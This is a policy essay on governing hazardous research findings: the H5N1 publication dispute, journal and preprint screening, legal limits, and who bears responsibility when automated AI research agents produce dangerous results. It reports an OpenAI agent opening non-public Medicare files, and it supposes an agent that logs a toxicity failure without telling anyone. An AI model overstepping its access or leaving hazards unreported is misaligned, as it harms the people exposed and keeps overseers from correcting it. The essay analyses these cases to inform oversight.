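Kawaoka's paper came out about seven months after the first delivery to NSABB, and Fouchier's a little over eight months after it. Ordinary peer review would have taken some of that time anyway. A board of experts, two journals, WHO and two governments delayed the papers by some months and obtained revisions, but did not keep the methods private. The board had dropped its first recommendation before either paper came out, but Michael Imperiale, who was on the board, told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that the journals, the authors and NIH had not heeded it.

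The main finding, that the experiment had worked, was also public before the review began. Redaction could have hidden only the methods, and NSABB noted that both groups had used well-known techniques. The Dutch control came even later, with officials granting the licence at least six months after an earlier version of the manuscript had reached the United States.

The lack of a secure channel probably mattered most, because it left the journals with a choice between publishing everything and keeping useful information from health officials. The whole board, including the dissenters, agreed that there was a critical need for such a channel. In November 2012 NSABB described four features that might justify restricting a paper on H5N1:

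- the work produces a virus that could do substantial harm;
- the harm could come soon;
- countermeasures are missing or inadequate;
- a person could misuse the results with little further information and readily available skills and materials.

This was useful advice on which papers to restrict, but the board left the design of the channel to later discussions.

In 2012, *Nature* adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or sending them only to selected readers. Its editor, Philip Campbell, gave the reasons to a committee whose work appears in the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017). He asked who would hold the missing data, who would decide which scientists could see them, and how a university or public health laboratory could keep them confidential. He also worried that other scientists could not reproduce redacted work.

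Enemark suggests a permit for "targeted export", which would let a government approve sending a paper to selected recipients when it was unsure about full publication. He concedes that this would probably do less for the authors' careers than full publication would. The permit would give officials a third option, but they would still need answers to Campbell's questions. In 2025, participants at the National Academies workshop were still suggesting, as a possible next step, defining what a controlled-access platform should be able to do, so an automated laboratory that made a dangerous discovery today would face much the same choice as the two journals did in 2012.

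### How many papers journals refuse

The available figures suggest that journals almost never reject a paper because it is dangerous. Most of the figures below come from the 2017 National Academies report, and the one for the American Society for Microbiology (ASM) is from the 2025 workshop.

| Who reported | What they reported |
|---|---|
| 28 major life-science journals, 2009 survey | Few of the English-language publishers had formal biosecurity policies, and none of the Russian and Chinese ones did |
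| 155 journals, 2011 survey | 7.7 percent had a written dual-use policy, and 5.8 percent had reviewed dual-use research in the past five years |
| 127 chief editors in 27 countries, 2012 survey | 11 had experience of biosecurity review, and none had ever refused a paper on those grounds |
| *Nature*, papers from 2015 and 2016 | Six papers needed a technical assessment, and the journal refused none because of risk |
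| NSABB, 2004 to 2017 | The board reviewed six manuscripts |
| ASM journals, up to April 2025 | A committee checks papers of concern. It has refused none, but has asked authors for changes |

The surveys are more than a decade old, and journals may have become stricter. The 2011 survey had a 39 percent response rate, and journals interested in the subject may have been more likely to reply. The *Nature* figure covers very few papers. If the journal on average refused one in three of the papers it assessed, six in a row would still pass about 9 percent of the time.

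A low refusal rate could mean that dangerous papers are rare, that journals can usually make them safe by asking for changes, or that editors don't recognise the danger. Imperiale thinks that editors and reviewers lack the training to identify dual-use research and that it is unfair to ask them to. The biologist Tim Stearns told the same committee that relatively few practising scientists have the background to assess it. ASM's committee includes a diverse group of experts, which should help, but it relies on editors to send it the right papers.

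A worried editor can ask for advice, but the procedure is unclear. Carrie Wolinetz of NIH told the committee that an author who emailed her office about a manuscript might prompt discussions between agencies and even an NSABB review. She admitted that this process was not transparent, but doubted that such rare cases justified a bureaucratic one. A bureaucratic process would probably be justified if automated research made these cases common.

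Rejecting a paper may also achieve little by itself, because authors can send it to another journal. Imperiale warned the 2025 workshop that some might keep trying until one accepted it.

### Checks at preprint servers

Preprint servers usually post a paper within days. Richard Sever, whose organisation, Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Press, had long run bioRxiv and its medical counterpart medRxiv, told the 2025 workshop that both servers screen papers for potentially dangerous material. Papers that appear riskier go through more stages of review. He compared this to ASM's process, but said the servers needed more resources and a way of knowing what to worry about. The screening evidently lets through papers that deserve a second look, since Sharma and colleagues' model flagged 232 abstracts already on bioRxiv.

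Moderators at arXiv mainly check whether a paper fits the subject and meets basic scholarly standards. This can keep out nonsense, but a sound paper on a weakness in widely used software could pass both checks.

Dryad, a repository for research data, shows that closer checking is possible. Jennifer Gibson told the workshop that its curators examine every submission for sensitive or private data. If Dryad decides not to publish something, its staff direct the authors to a repository with tighter access, but this safeguard depends on the curators recognising the hazard.

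Preprints also weaken journals' checks. Inder Verma, then representing the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, asked the earlier committee what a journal should do about material that was public before any reviewer saw it. The committee found no agreed answer. A journal could still refuse such a paper, but this would mainly withhold its endorsement.

### What the 2025 workshop proposed

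The National Academies held a workshop in April 2025 on how scientists should share biological research done on computers. About 250 people attended, and many wanted risks reviewed well before publication, when researchers and funders could still change the work. The National Academies stress that the workshop's proposals are the views of individual participants.

The participants' main proposal was a system of tiers in which low-risk research would remain open and higher-risk work would get more review and possibly restricted access. An expert working group would write the framework, starting with the most dangerous activities, and a group of government agencies could advise on particular cases. Participants also suggested a list of "capabilities of concern", so that researchers could consider what a new model would enable people to do as well as which pathogens it involved.

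Some groups discussed registering every computational project in advance, with a risk assessment even for the safest projects. Gibson thought researchers might receive academic credit for registering one, which would give them a reason to do it. Another suggestion was to pay people for finding hazards, as software companies do for security flaws.

Several proposals dealt with what to do once a result exists. Sever suggested releasing a finding in steps. The framework could also include "if-then" commitments, which would state in advance what should happen if a later discovery made an apparently safe result dangerous. These would suit automated research, where later experiments can show why an earlier result matters.

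Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory was sceptical about tiered access because some products, such as a system for designing biological molecules, are hard to release in part; a person either has access or doesn't. His laboratory already reviews computational work for dual-use risk, but he said it lacked the tools and policies to make consistent decisions about releasing data and models.

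The workshop's emphasis on early review fits the lesson of H5N1. Early review works less well for a hazardous result that no one was looking for, because the reviewers may have found nothing wrong. Such a result needs another check before release, and participants did not agree on who should do it.

### Publishing without a journal

The owner of an automated system may not need a journal or preprint server to publish its results. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. According to the company's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, many came with proofs that a computer can check, while the others could contain errors. A computer check can establish that a theorem is true, but not whether it would help someone break an encryption standard. If one of the manuscripts had contained such a theorem, no outside editor could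 have stopped its publication, because OpenAI alone decided what to publish.

The developers of The AI Scientist, a system that automates machine learning research, were more cautious. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes how they sent three of the system's papers to a 2025 workshop at ICLR, a leading AI conference, after the conference's leaders and the workshop's organisers had agreed to the experiment. People chose the most promising outputs, but the system did the research and wrote the papers without human edits. The reviewers knew that a machine had written some of the 43 papers under review, but not which ones.

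One of the three papers scored 6, 7 and 6, which was above the average acceptance threshold, and the organisers said they would very probably have accepted it. The developers withdrew it, as they had planned, because they did not want to set a precedent for publishing fully automated research before scientists had agreed on standards for disclosing and evaluating it. The workshop accepted about 70 percent of submissions, so its review was a fairly easy test. The result still shows that a machine-written paper can pass peer review, and this one stayed out of the workshop only because its developers withdrew it.

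Hazard was not the reason for the withdrawal, although Yamada and colleagues mention dangerous experiments among the possible harms of such systems. The AI Scientist also reviews its own papers, using software that scores soundness, presentation and contribution and gives an overall verdict. A dangerous paper could do well on all of these.

### Rules on machine-written papers

Leading journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, and the preprint server arXiv began to set rules on AI-written text in 2023. The rules generally bar listing an AI program as an author and require people to disclose significant use of AI and take responsibility for the paper. They are mainly about credit, honesty and quality. They may help with hazards indirectly, because an editor has a person to question, but that person may know little about a result that the software found and wrote up.

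The AI conference NeurIPS comes closer to asking about hazards, with an author checklist that includes questions on harmful uses and on safeguards for releasing risky models or data. The workshop proceedings cite the checklist as an example of what biology might adopt. Its questions apply to all papers, however they were written. Authors fill it in themselves, so it is most useful when someone has already thought of the danger.

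A hazard check that applied only to machine-written papers would probably miss many of them. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues report that disclosure rules have done little to reduce undisclosed AI writing, and that fabricated citations have appeared in papers accepted at leading venues. If editors can't reliably tell which papers a machine wrote, it makes more sense to check every paper in a sensitive field.

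### Legal limits on stopping publication

American policy strongly favours publication. Under NSDD-189, a presidential directive, the government may not restrict the reporting of federally funded research unless it has classified the work or a statute allows the restriction. This leaves few ways to hold back a hazardous result that turns up in an unclassified project. Imperiale and David Relman of Stanford University argued that some biology falls into a grey area between openly shared and classified research, but the directive has no category for such work.

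Export controls leave large gaps, as the lawyers Kimberly Strosnider, Doron Hindin and Peter Trooboff explained in a paper for the 2017 National Academies report. The Commerce Department's rules cover technology connected with dozens of microbes but exempt published information, so researchers can generally remove unclassified work from those rules by posting it online, however sensitive it is, unless a grant or other restriction forbids it. The State Department's stricter rules cover only the most dangerous weaponised pathogens. Neither set of rules applies when Americans share information with one another inside the United States, or when a paper comes in from abroad, as Fouchier's did.

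Export controls could discourage the careful handling that a review panel might want. A laboratory that posts a hazardous finding publicly may be free of these controls, while one that sends it privately to a few foreign vaccine developers may need a licence. This was the law as of 2017, and details may have changed. Strosnider and Hindin also warned that tighter controls might lead authors to skip voluntary security reviews and publish immediately. A government that wants restricted sharing should at least make sure it isn't harder than full publication.

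Controls on privately funded results would also raise constitutional questions about free speech. In 2016 a federal appeals court allowed the State Department to stop an American from posting computer files for making guns with 3D printers. Two judges thought national security outweighed his right to free speech, while a third thought the restriction violated the First Amendment. The government had won such cases up to then, sometimes narrowly. It might also win one about a pathogen, but it would probably find it harder to justify restricting a theorem or an untested biological design, because the harm is less direct than with a file that makes a gun.

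### What journals can still do

Sever told the 2025 workshop that journals can and should act as gatekeepers, and they have some advantages in that role. Most scientists want credit for their work and will make the changes an editor asks for. This willingness matters a lot for unsought results, because the authors usually mean no harm and may not have noticed the problem. In an automated project, a referee could be the first specialist to read a particular result closely. ASM's experience suggests that a journal can reduce a paper's risk without rejecting it.

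Journals also influence what scientists think they ought to do. In the 2012 survey, about three-quarters of editors agreed that they had a responsibility to consider biosecurity, but they disagreed about how. The H5N1 methods were published despite the dispute over them, but the dispute led flu researchers to pause their work for a year and exposed gaps in the rules for funders. According to Epstein, the American policy of March 2012 would have required a review of both H5N1 projects before they began.

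This is a good reason to keep the checks at journals, but it applies mainly to people who want to publish in them. Workshop participants noted that industry researchers have limited incentives to publish in journals. A company could ask outside experts to review its results before release, and a journal's committee might be well placed to help, but for now this would be voluntary.

Publishers could make it easier to judge how much journal checks achieve by reporting each year how many papers they flagged for dual-use risk, sent to experts, and changed or refused. They should also record who noticed each problem and whether the paper was already public. Suppose a publisher flagged 50 papers in a year and 35 were already on preprint servers. Its review could have kept at most 15 from becoming public, and fewer if some authors had posted their results elsewhere.

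Publishers could also check whether refused papers later appeared in other journals, and ask specialists to read a random sample of unflagged papers. If most flagged papers were new to the public and most authors accepted changes, journals would deserve more money and training to review them. The money would do more good at preprint servers and in laboratories if most flagged papers were already online or soon came out elsewhere. These totals would reveal very little to a malicious reader, provided publishers did not name the papers.

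## Who is responsible for a dangerous result no one set out to find

If an editor asks for an explanation of a dangerous result in a machine-written paper, its author may truthfully reply that the software chose the experiment and nobody expected the outcome. Most people would accept that excuse from someone who had taken reasonable care, but not from someone who had never looked at the data. Automated research makes it harder to say what reasonable care is and who should have taken it.

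### When blame is fair

People usually blame someone for harm only if that person knew or should have known about the danger, could have prevented it, and had a duty to do so but failed. A chemist who leaves poison in an unlabelled flask on a shared bench meets all three conditions. If a cleaner then pours the poison down the sink, the cleaner causes the pollution but has no way of knowing what was in the flask, so most people would blame the chemist.

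Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, give a similar list and add that only a moral agent can be responsible. They think current AI systems are not moral agents because these systems lack sentience, self-awareness and moral emotions.

Each condition weakens when an agent chooses the line of inquiry. A scientist who picks an experiment has normally thought about what it might produce, while one who sets a goal and reads a weekly score may never hear of the experiment. She can still switch the system off, but this doesn't help until she has a reason to do it. Her duties also become vaguer. Scientists learn their duties along with tasks such as designing a study or checking data, and when software takes over a task, nobody may tell her that the duty is still hers. In *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, Wei,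 Yang and colleagues (2025) describe the scientist's role as moving from executor to strategist, who steps in when the agent's outputs drift from the intended path. But a hazard found during a successful search may not look like drift.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) summarises his argument that responsibility requires knowledge and control, and that people have too little of both when a machine goes on learning as it is used. On this view, society must either use such machines and accept that sometimes nobody is to blame, or insist on blame and give up the machines.

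Robert Sparrow applied the idea to autonomous weapons in 2007. He argued that if such a weapon did something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, it would be unfair to blame the programmer, who may have warned that the weapon could choose bad targets, or the commanding officer, who did not control the choice. He also thought punishing the machine would make no sense. He concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths. His conclusion is harder to apply to laboratories because weapons are meant to kill, while nearly all experiments harm nobody. A ban on learning systems in research would give up a great deal to avoid a rare problem.

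Hosseini, Murad and Resnik (2026) apply the argument to science in *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research*, an essay in the Hastings Center Report. They compare researchers who rely too much on agents with drivers who crash while using Tesla's driving assistance. The machine cannot be accountable, and researchers who lacked training, did not know the agent's limits or could not check its results would not be fully responsible either. They worry about this gap in responsibility partly because agents might help design pathogens or toxins.

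Their examples may prove less than they intend. If a researcher lacked training, someone usually decided to give her the agent anyway, and if nobody could check the results, someone decided to use the system anyway. Her ignorance partly excuses her, but much of the blame then falls on whoever made the earlier decision.

### An enzyme with a poisonous by-product

In a hypothetical case, a detergent company has a federal grant to find an enzyme that removes grease in cold water. A company scientist gives the goal to an AI agent, which runs on its developer's servers. The agent sends designs to a contract laboratory, where robots make and test them.

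On 12 March one design leaves a by-product that fails the laboratory's routine toxicity test. The agent records the reading and drops the design because it cleans badly. The scientist sees only a weekly list of the best designs. In April a laboratory technician falls ill after clearing out old samples. On 12 May the scientist, looking for something else, finds the entry and realises what it means.

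| | Knew | Could have known | Owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| User (the company and its scientist) | The goal and the best designs | The toxicity reading, by opening the full results | A check on what the agent had found, and a halt if it was dangerous |
| Laboratory | That its machines ran toxicity tests | The reading, from its own instruments | A safe workplace, and a warning to the customer |
| Developer | How the agent generally behaved | Whether the agent reported toxic results to people | Tests of this behaviour, and a warning or an alert |
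| Funder | The approved plan | That the plan named nobody to read the results | A question about it before paying |

The company seems most to blame, because it started the search and could have looked at the results on any day. The scientist's share would shrink if the developer had told her that the weekly list included safety problems, since she would have had good reason to rely on it. The laboratory's share depends partly on its contract. A robotic laboratory might promise not to look at customers' data, which protects trade secrets but keeps the people closest to the hazard from checking for it. Even so, the laboratory owed its technician a warning about the samples. The developer knew nothing about this by-product, but it could have tested the agent with harmless stand-ins for toxic results. The funder could have done the least.

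This division roughly follows King, who thinks responsibility should depend on who had control, who knew of or could reasonably have foreseen the harm, who could have prevented it, and who had formal duties. He rejects the idea that whoever presses the final button is responsible for everything.

Suppose nobody had run a toxicity test because nobody had reason to run one on a grease-removing enzyme. Reading every result would then not have revealed the danger. The company, laboratory, developer and funder could all fairly say that they had been careful, and the technician would still be ill. This case comes close to the gap that Matthias described. In the original case, the information existed and several people could have read it, so they shared the blame.

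*Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that agents do not fundamentally change accountability, provided it is always clear which person or AI took each action, and why. It also assumes that human experts would always lead highly sensitive research. The enzyme project is a problem for both points because nobody had any reason to call it sensitive before the test failed, and even a perfect record of the agent's actions would not show whose job it was to read the record.

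### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that the responsibility gap is really at least four problems, with different causes.

A **culpability gap** exists when everyone involved has a legitimate excuse. Large organisations produced such gaps long before AI. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands, in which many small contributions add up to a harm that no single person chose. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) describes how AI agents add more contributions, because the developer's instructions, the user's request, the agent's own text and the behaviour of other software can all shape one action.

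A **moral accountability gap** exists when people cannot explain to one another why something happened. The technician might reasonably ask why work continued after the failed test, and the company scientist may have no answer. She could ask the agent, but *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) warns that its answers may not reflect how it reached a decision, and that it faces no consequences for unreliable answers.

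A **public accountability gap** affects public bodies that have to justify their decisions. The agency that paid for the enzyme could face questions from Congress even though private firms held most of the information.

An **active responsibility gap** exists when the people who should prevent harm do not realise that this is their job, or lack the skill or motivation to do it. This gap was the problem in the original enzyme case, where the scientist, the laboratory and the developer could each have caught the reading, and each could have assumed that someone else would. It is the easiest of the four gaps to close, because someone can assign the job before the work begins.

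### Philosophers who deny the gap

Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology has not created a responsibility gap, so he rejects both the pessimists who want to halt AI systems and the optimists who want to fill the gap. He treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new kinds of machine. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge volume on AI, also denies that autonomous AI causes a gap.

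Simpson and Müller, whose 2016 argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, accept that AI can cause harm for which nobody is culpable, but they do not think this is new or always wrong. Society accepts that bridges sometimes collapse even after everyone has taken proper precautions. But engineers have had a long time to agree on what those precautions are. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that the dispute is about whether anyone can set comparable standards for AI. There is no agreed standard for how much of an automated laboratory's output a person should read.

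The most useful denial for the enzyme case is Kiener's, in *AI and Responsibility*. He thinks that AI produces too many responsible people instead of too few. He separates being answerable from being blameworthy. He holds that people are answerable for a harm if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against it, even if they did everything right. His example is a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver isn't at fault, but it would be appalling for him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. He owes the family an explanation, and "I did my best, but I failed" may be enough.

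Even in the version with no toxicity test, the sick technician could demand an explanation from the company and the laboratory, and perhaps from the developer. This seems right, and an argument about blame would not give her that claim to an explanation. But Kiener acknowledges that having so many responsible people is hard to deal with in practice. If four organisations each owe an explanation, each may wait for the others to give it.

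John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome because machines can relieve people of terrible decisions. That might apply to a doctor choosing which patient gets the last ventilator. It doesn't fit the enzyme case, where someone only had to read a test result.

### Negligence and strict liability

Courts have to decide such cases even if philosophers disagree. In common-law countries such as the United States, Britain and Australia, someone suing for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would, and caused harm of a foreseeable kind.

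A well-known American test, from a 1947 opinion by the judge Learned Hand, treats it as careless to skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *P* × *L*

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm, and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose the enzyme project has a 1 in 100 chance of producing something harmful. If having a person read all the results costs $50,000, skipping that review is careless only if the loss would exceed $5 million. If an automatic alert for failed toxicity tests costs $1,000, leaving it out is careless if the loss would exceed $100,000, which one serious illness could easily do. Courts rarely make this calculation explicitly, but the comparison suggests that a duty to install obvious alerts would be much easier to defend than a duty to read everything.

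Foreseeability matters most for unsought results. In 1961 the Privy Council, then the highest court of appeal for Australia, held that the charterers of a ship that leaked oil into Sydney Harbour were not liable for the fire damage that followed, because nobody could reasonably have expected that oil to burn on water. But a claimant doesn't usually have to show that the exact details were predictable. Laboratory samples can obviously poison people who handle them, so the technician could have a good claim even though nobody had predicted this by-product.

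The outcome could differ if a stranger learned of the by-product and used it to poison people. Courts often treat a deliberate crime as breaking the causal link between the original carelessness and the harm, unless the defendant should have guarded against that crime. If the scientist found the entry before anyone was hurt, nobody would have a negligence claim, however dangerous the information was.

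As researchers publish more warnings that automated systems can produce hazards nobody sought, a company may also find it harder to say that it could not have foreseen one.

Under strict liability, as Kiener explains, evidence of due diligence makes no difference. The law has long applied it to activities such as blasting with explosives and to many defective products. If it applied here, the technician would not have to prove who should have read what. She would still have to show what made her ill, and the company would have to be able to pay. A firm worth $10 million cannot compensate people for a $10 billion outbreak, so liability for one gives it little more reason to be careful than liability for $10 million in harm.

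*Position* (2026), a paper on AI agents in scientific teams, notes that the law on AI is still changing. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to prove their claims, but later withdrew it. A separate EU directive on product liability, which member states must apply from December 2026, treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. An article on the website AIhub therefore goes too far in treating the withdrawal as part of a retreat that leaves an accountability vacuum. But the product liability directive compensates people for harm such as injury and damaged property, so it would not help with a dangerous finding that has not yet hurt anyone.

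### The penalty for failing to recognise a hazard

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 allows penalties for missing unanticipated DGOF before anyone is hurt. Besides the five-year bar on new funding, a scientist or institution may lose current federal grants, and agencies may treat a scientist's violation as the employer's.

The enzyme project probably would not count as DGOF, because the policy's seven outcomes mostly describe making an existing biological agent more dangerous. If the agency decided that it did count, perhaps because the bacterium that makes the enzyme had become harmful, the company could lose its grant, and so might the laboratory if it has federal funding. The developer has no grant to lose. If the company had paid for the project itself and taken no federal money, the policy would only have encouraged it to set up similar oversight. According to the policy, stopping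 all such research would require further legislation.

The policy's wording allows a penalty even when the scientist wasn't careless. An agency *may* impose the penalty, so it can consider the scientist's efforts, but the policy doesn't require it to. The same five-year maximum applies to deliberately attesting that a project is safe when it isn't, so a laboratory that lies faces the same maximum as one that honestly misses a result, which is hard to justify.

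Another provision may also expose people who avoid looking at their results to liability. Agencies must make compliance with the policy "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, the main American law against defrauding the government. Under that law, the government can recover three times its losses, and knowledge includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard for the truth. A company that told the agency it was complying while arranging never to see its own results would be taking a serious legal risk, though a merely disorganised company would probably be safer.

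Rules on research misconduct do not fill the gap. In the United States they cover only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism, though a person can commit these recklessly. *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct* (Resnik and Hosseini, 2026) quotes a 2024 federal definition of recklessness as "indifference to a known risk" of these offences. It argues that using AI without checking its output for them is reckless, but reports only a few findings of misconduct based on recklessness alone. The company scientist was arguably just as indifferent, but missing a hazard is not misconduct under these rules, and she invented and copied nothing.

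### Why an AI system cannot be an author

Journals hold authors responsible for what they publish, so they do not allow AI programs to be named as authors. Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock (2026), in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents*, defend this rule by arguing that a program cannot take moral responsibility for a paper or validly consent to its publication. They say human authors should oversee the agent, disclose what it did, and answer for the work afterwards.

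One objection is that some papers would have no eligible author. If an agent does nearly everything and a person only reads the draft, the person has not contributed enough to qualify and the agent is barred. Resnik and colleagues answer that people should contribute more from the start. This could also help people notice hazards, since someone who has to earn authorship is more likely to read the results.

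They recognise that holding scientists responsible for an agent's misconduct may seem harsh, because supervisors do not usually take full responsibility for what their students do, but they reply that leaving nobody responsible would be indefensible. This is a good reason to assign responsibility before the work starts, but it doesn't show that any particular person deserves blame afterwards. The authorship rules would also have no effect in the enzyme case, because the company had no plans to publish.

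### The Medicare files and the eMudhra keys

Two computer security incidents in 2026 show parts of the problem. In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August and reported it in September.

The agent was OpenAI's own, so there was little doubt that OpenAI was responsible for the incident. But the company learned of it about two months after it happened, roughly as long as the invented enzyme entry lay unread. If a 24-hour reporting deadline had started when the agent opened the files, OpenAI would have missed it before anyone there knew of the incident. The incident is only an analogy, because the agent opened existing private files and did not discover anything new.

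The other incident concerned eMudhra, an Indian company that issues the digital certificates websites use to prove their identity. The Hindustan Times reports that on 20 October browser security teams received an email containing eight private keys, which the company had issued. A secure key would have more than a hundred digits, but none of these had more than three, and one was "4". The email was signed "Wayne", and eMudhra said the sender had "possibly" used AI. Sundararajan, a computer scientist writing in the Indian Express, dates the researcher's report to 17 October, so there may have been an earlier message. She says the weak keys could have let hackers impersonate websites.

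eMudhra should answer for the keys, whoever Wayne is, because it issued them and could have checked their length. But nobody can ask Wayne how he or she found them, or who else received them. If an AI system found them, its developer may not know either.

Wayne's anonymous report was still useful, because the browser teams could check the keys. A rule requiring every reporter to give a name and accept responsibility might have discouraged the report. An anonymous warning about the enzyme's by-product would be harder to use, because someone would have to repeat a dangerous test or get access to the original data to check it.

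### A named person or a liable developer

Hosseini and colleagues suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. If the guarantor also had to look for hazards, the role would directly address the active responsibility gap. In the enzyme case, that person would have known that reading the failed tests was their job. Nyholm and Lang make a related proposal for medical AI that doctors cannot fully understand. They think the people involved should voluntarily accept some responsibility for things that are not strictly their fault.

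The company could appoint a guarantor who can do little except take the blame, such as someone with 20 projects, no access to the raw data and no power to stop the robots. King warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process can create an illusion of accountability. The role makes sense only if the guarantor has enough time, access and authority, and an employer that doesn't provide these should be responsible for what the guarantor misses.

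The attraction of making the developer liable is that one developer could add a toxicity alert for all its customers at once, more cheaply than each of them could build one. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that, at least at first, whoever creates a system will hold both the responsibility and the credit for its results. This is somewhat fair, because a company that advertises its agent's discoveries has a weak case for holding customers responsible for the dangerous ones.

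But the developer often cannot see what the laboratory measures. If it were liable for every hazard, it would want to monitor its customers' research closely, which many customers would resist, or it might refuse to work with biologists at all. A developer that lets anyone download its model could not monitor how it is used. It therefore seems fairer to make developers liable for failures they could have found by testing, such as an agent that detects a toxic result and doesn't report it, and to leave the rest with the people who run the project.

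### A duty to read the output

Resnik, Hauswald and their colleagues say that scientists must carefully review an AI system's data and results because projects sometimes produce unanticipated findings. They mainly want to stop people from publishing dangerous knowledge, but the same review could have warned the laboratory before its technician touched the samples.

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* points out that agents can run for days or weeks, so nobody could fulfill a duty to read everything they produce. People would sign a form saying they had read the output, and the form would then be evidence against them.

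A workable duty would be to arrange for a person to see unexpected results. Hosseini and colleagues describe ORGANA, a robotic chemistry assistant that flags unexpected outcomes and outliers for researchers to review. If the laboratory had used similar alerts and required someone to read them every week, a person would have seen the enzyme result by 19 March. The laboratory could then have labelled or destroyed the samples before the technician handled them. This duty is also easy to check, because an inspector can see whether the alerts were switched on and whether anyone opened them.

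### When penalties reward not looking

A severe penalty for missing a hazard can make laboratories less careful, because a hazard that nobody looks for is also hard to prove. Suppose that one automated project in 100 produces a hazardous result. It costs $50,000 to check a project properly, and a laboratory that finds a hazard loses $1 million while the work stops. If the laboratory doesn't check, there is a 10 percent chance that someone else will discover the hazard later, and the laboratory will then lose $10 million in grants. The average costs per project are:

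- checking: $50,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $60,000
- not checking: 0.01 × 0.10 × $10,000,000 = $10,000

A laboratory that cared only about money would not check for hazards. To change that, the government would have to raise the penalty from $10 million to more than $60 million, which would bankrupt many laboratories, or ensure that more than 60 percent of missed hazards were discovered.

A much smaller fine would be enough if it penalised the failure to check, whether or not there was a hazard. If inspectors visited a quarter of projects, a fine of just over $200,000 for having no working alerts would make checking the cheaper choice. All these figures are invented, and most scientists care about more than money, but the comparison still suggests that a moderate penalty a laboratory is likely to face would do more good than a ruinous one it will probably escape.

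The five-year penalty also gives the company scientist a reason to hide the entry she finds on 12 May. If the agency thinks she should have recognised the result in March, reporting it means admitting to a two-month violation. If she deletes the entry, probably nobody will ever know. The technician's doctors, who need to know what made their patient ill, would then never hear about the by-product.

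No-fault reporting is meant to remove this temptation. American aviation has used a version of it since the 1970s. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days to a NASA programme can usually avoid a fine or suspension, and NASA removes names before sharing the lessons. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

A similar rule for research could set a reporting deadline that begins when a person first understands the result. The company scientist would have 24 hours to stop the project, tell the laboratory and report to the agency. In return, the agency would not punish the company for the late discovery, though it could still fine the company for running the project without alerts. The technician should keep every right to compensation. In most American states she could claim from the laboratory's workers' compensation insurance without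 proving that anyone was careless, and she might also be able to sue the company or the developer.

Some laboratories would abuse such a rule by reporting only when they were about to be caught. The agency could reduce this by refusing protection once an inspection had begun or someone else had reported the result. A few careless laboratories would still escape punishment, but that seems worth accepting to learn about hazards that would otherwise stay hidden.

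Agencies could test these ideas without any dangerous material. Automated laboratories could agree to let organisers insert a false toxicity reading into their results at some point in the next year. The organisers would record how many days a person took to ask about the reading and whether the laboratory reported it. Half the laboratories, chosen at random, would be promised protection from penalties. If 60 of 100 protected laboratories reported the reading and only 40 of 100 others did, the true difference would probably lie between about 6 and 34 percentage points, which would be good evidence for no-fault reporting. If laboratories in both groups always reported the reading once they noticed it, but took two months to notice, agencies would do better to require alerts.

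## Hazardous knowledge in agent logs, unpublished data and model weights

If the company scientist deleted the entry about the enzyme's by-product, the result would probably still exist elsewhere. The agent ran on its developer's servers, so the developer may have a copy of everything the agent read and wrote. The contract laboratory has the reading from its own instruments. The developer or the laboratory may also back up its files with a cloud provider. If the developer trains on customers' records, a later model may have learned from the entry.

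A panel or company that withholds a paper therefore controls only one copy of the finding. The other copies are easy to overlook because nobody made them for people to read.

### Where a withheld finding remains

Arrangements differ between laboratories, but the usual position is roughly this:

| Store | Who can read it | How long it lasts | Whether anyone can delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent logs | The research team, system administrators, and often the AI developer | Days to years, depending on settings | Yes, if the team knows where every copy is |
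| Rejected candidates and their scores | The team and any contract laboratory | Often indefinitely | Yes, but the same software may produce them again |
| Shared agent memory | Every connected agent, and people with access to the system | Until someone clears it | Partly, because agents may have copied entries elsewhere |
| Cloud backups | The provider, unless the customer encrypted them first | Often weeks or months after the original has gone | Usually only on the provider's schedule |
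| Model weights | Nobody directly, but users may get the finding by asking the model | As long as anyone has a copy | Reliably only by discarding the weights |

A log can be more useful to a thief than the paper would have been. The paper would describe what worked, but the log also records the failed attempts and often the agent's reasons for abandoning them, which could save the thief months of repeating the same mistakes.

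Laboratories also have good reasons to keep their rejected candidates. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* discusses markets in scientific data that would put a price on negative results. Such markets could stop other groups from wasting money on designs that don't work, but the failures for sale would include the enzyme that cleaned badly and left a poison behind. Deleting rejected candidates may also achieve little. For example, anyone with the drug-design software whose safety penalty was reversed could replace a deleted list of toxic molecules within a day.

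Shared memory lets agents leave notes for one another so they don't each have to start from scratch. A hazardous result from one project can therefore reach agents working on others.

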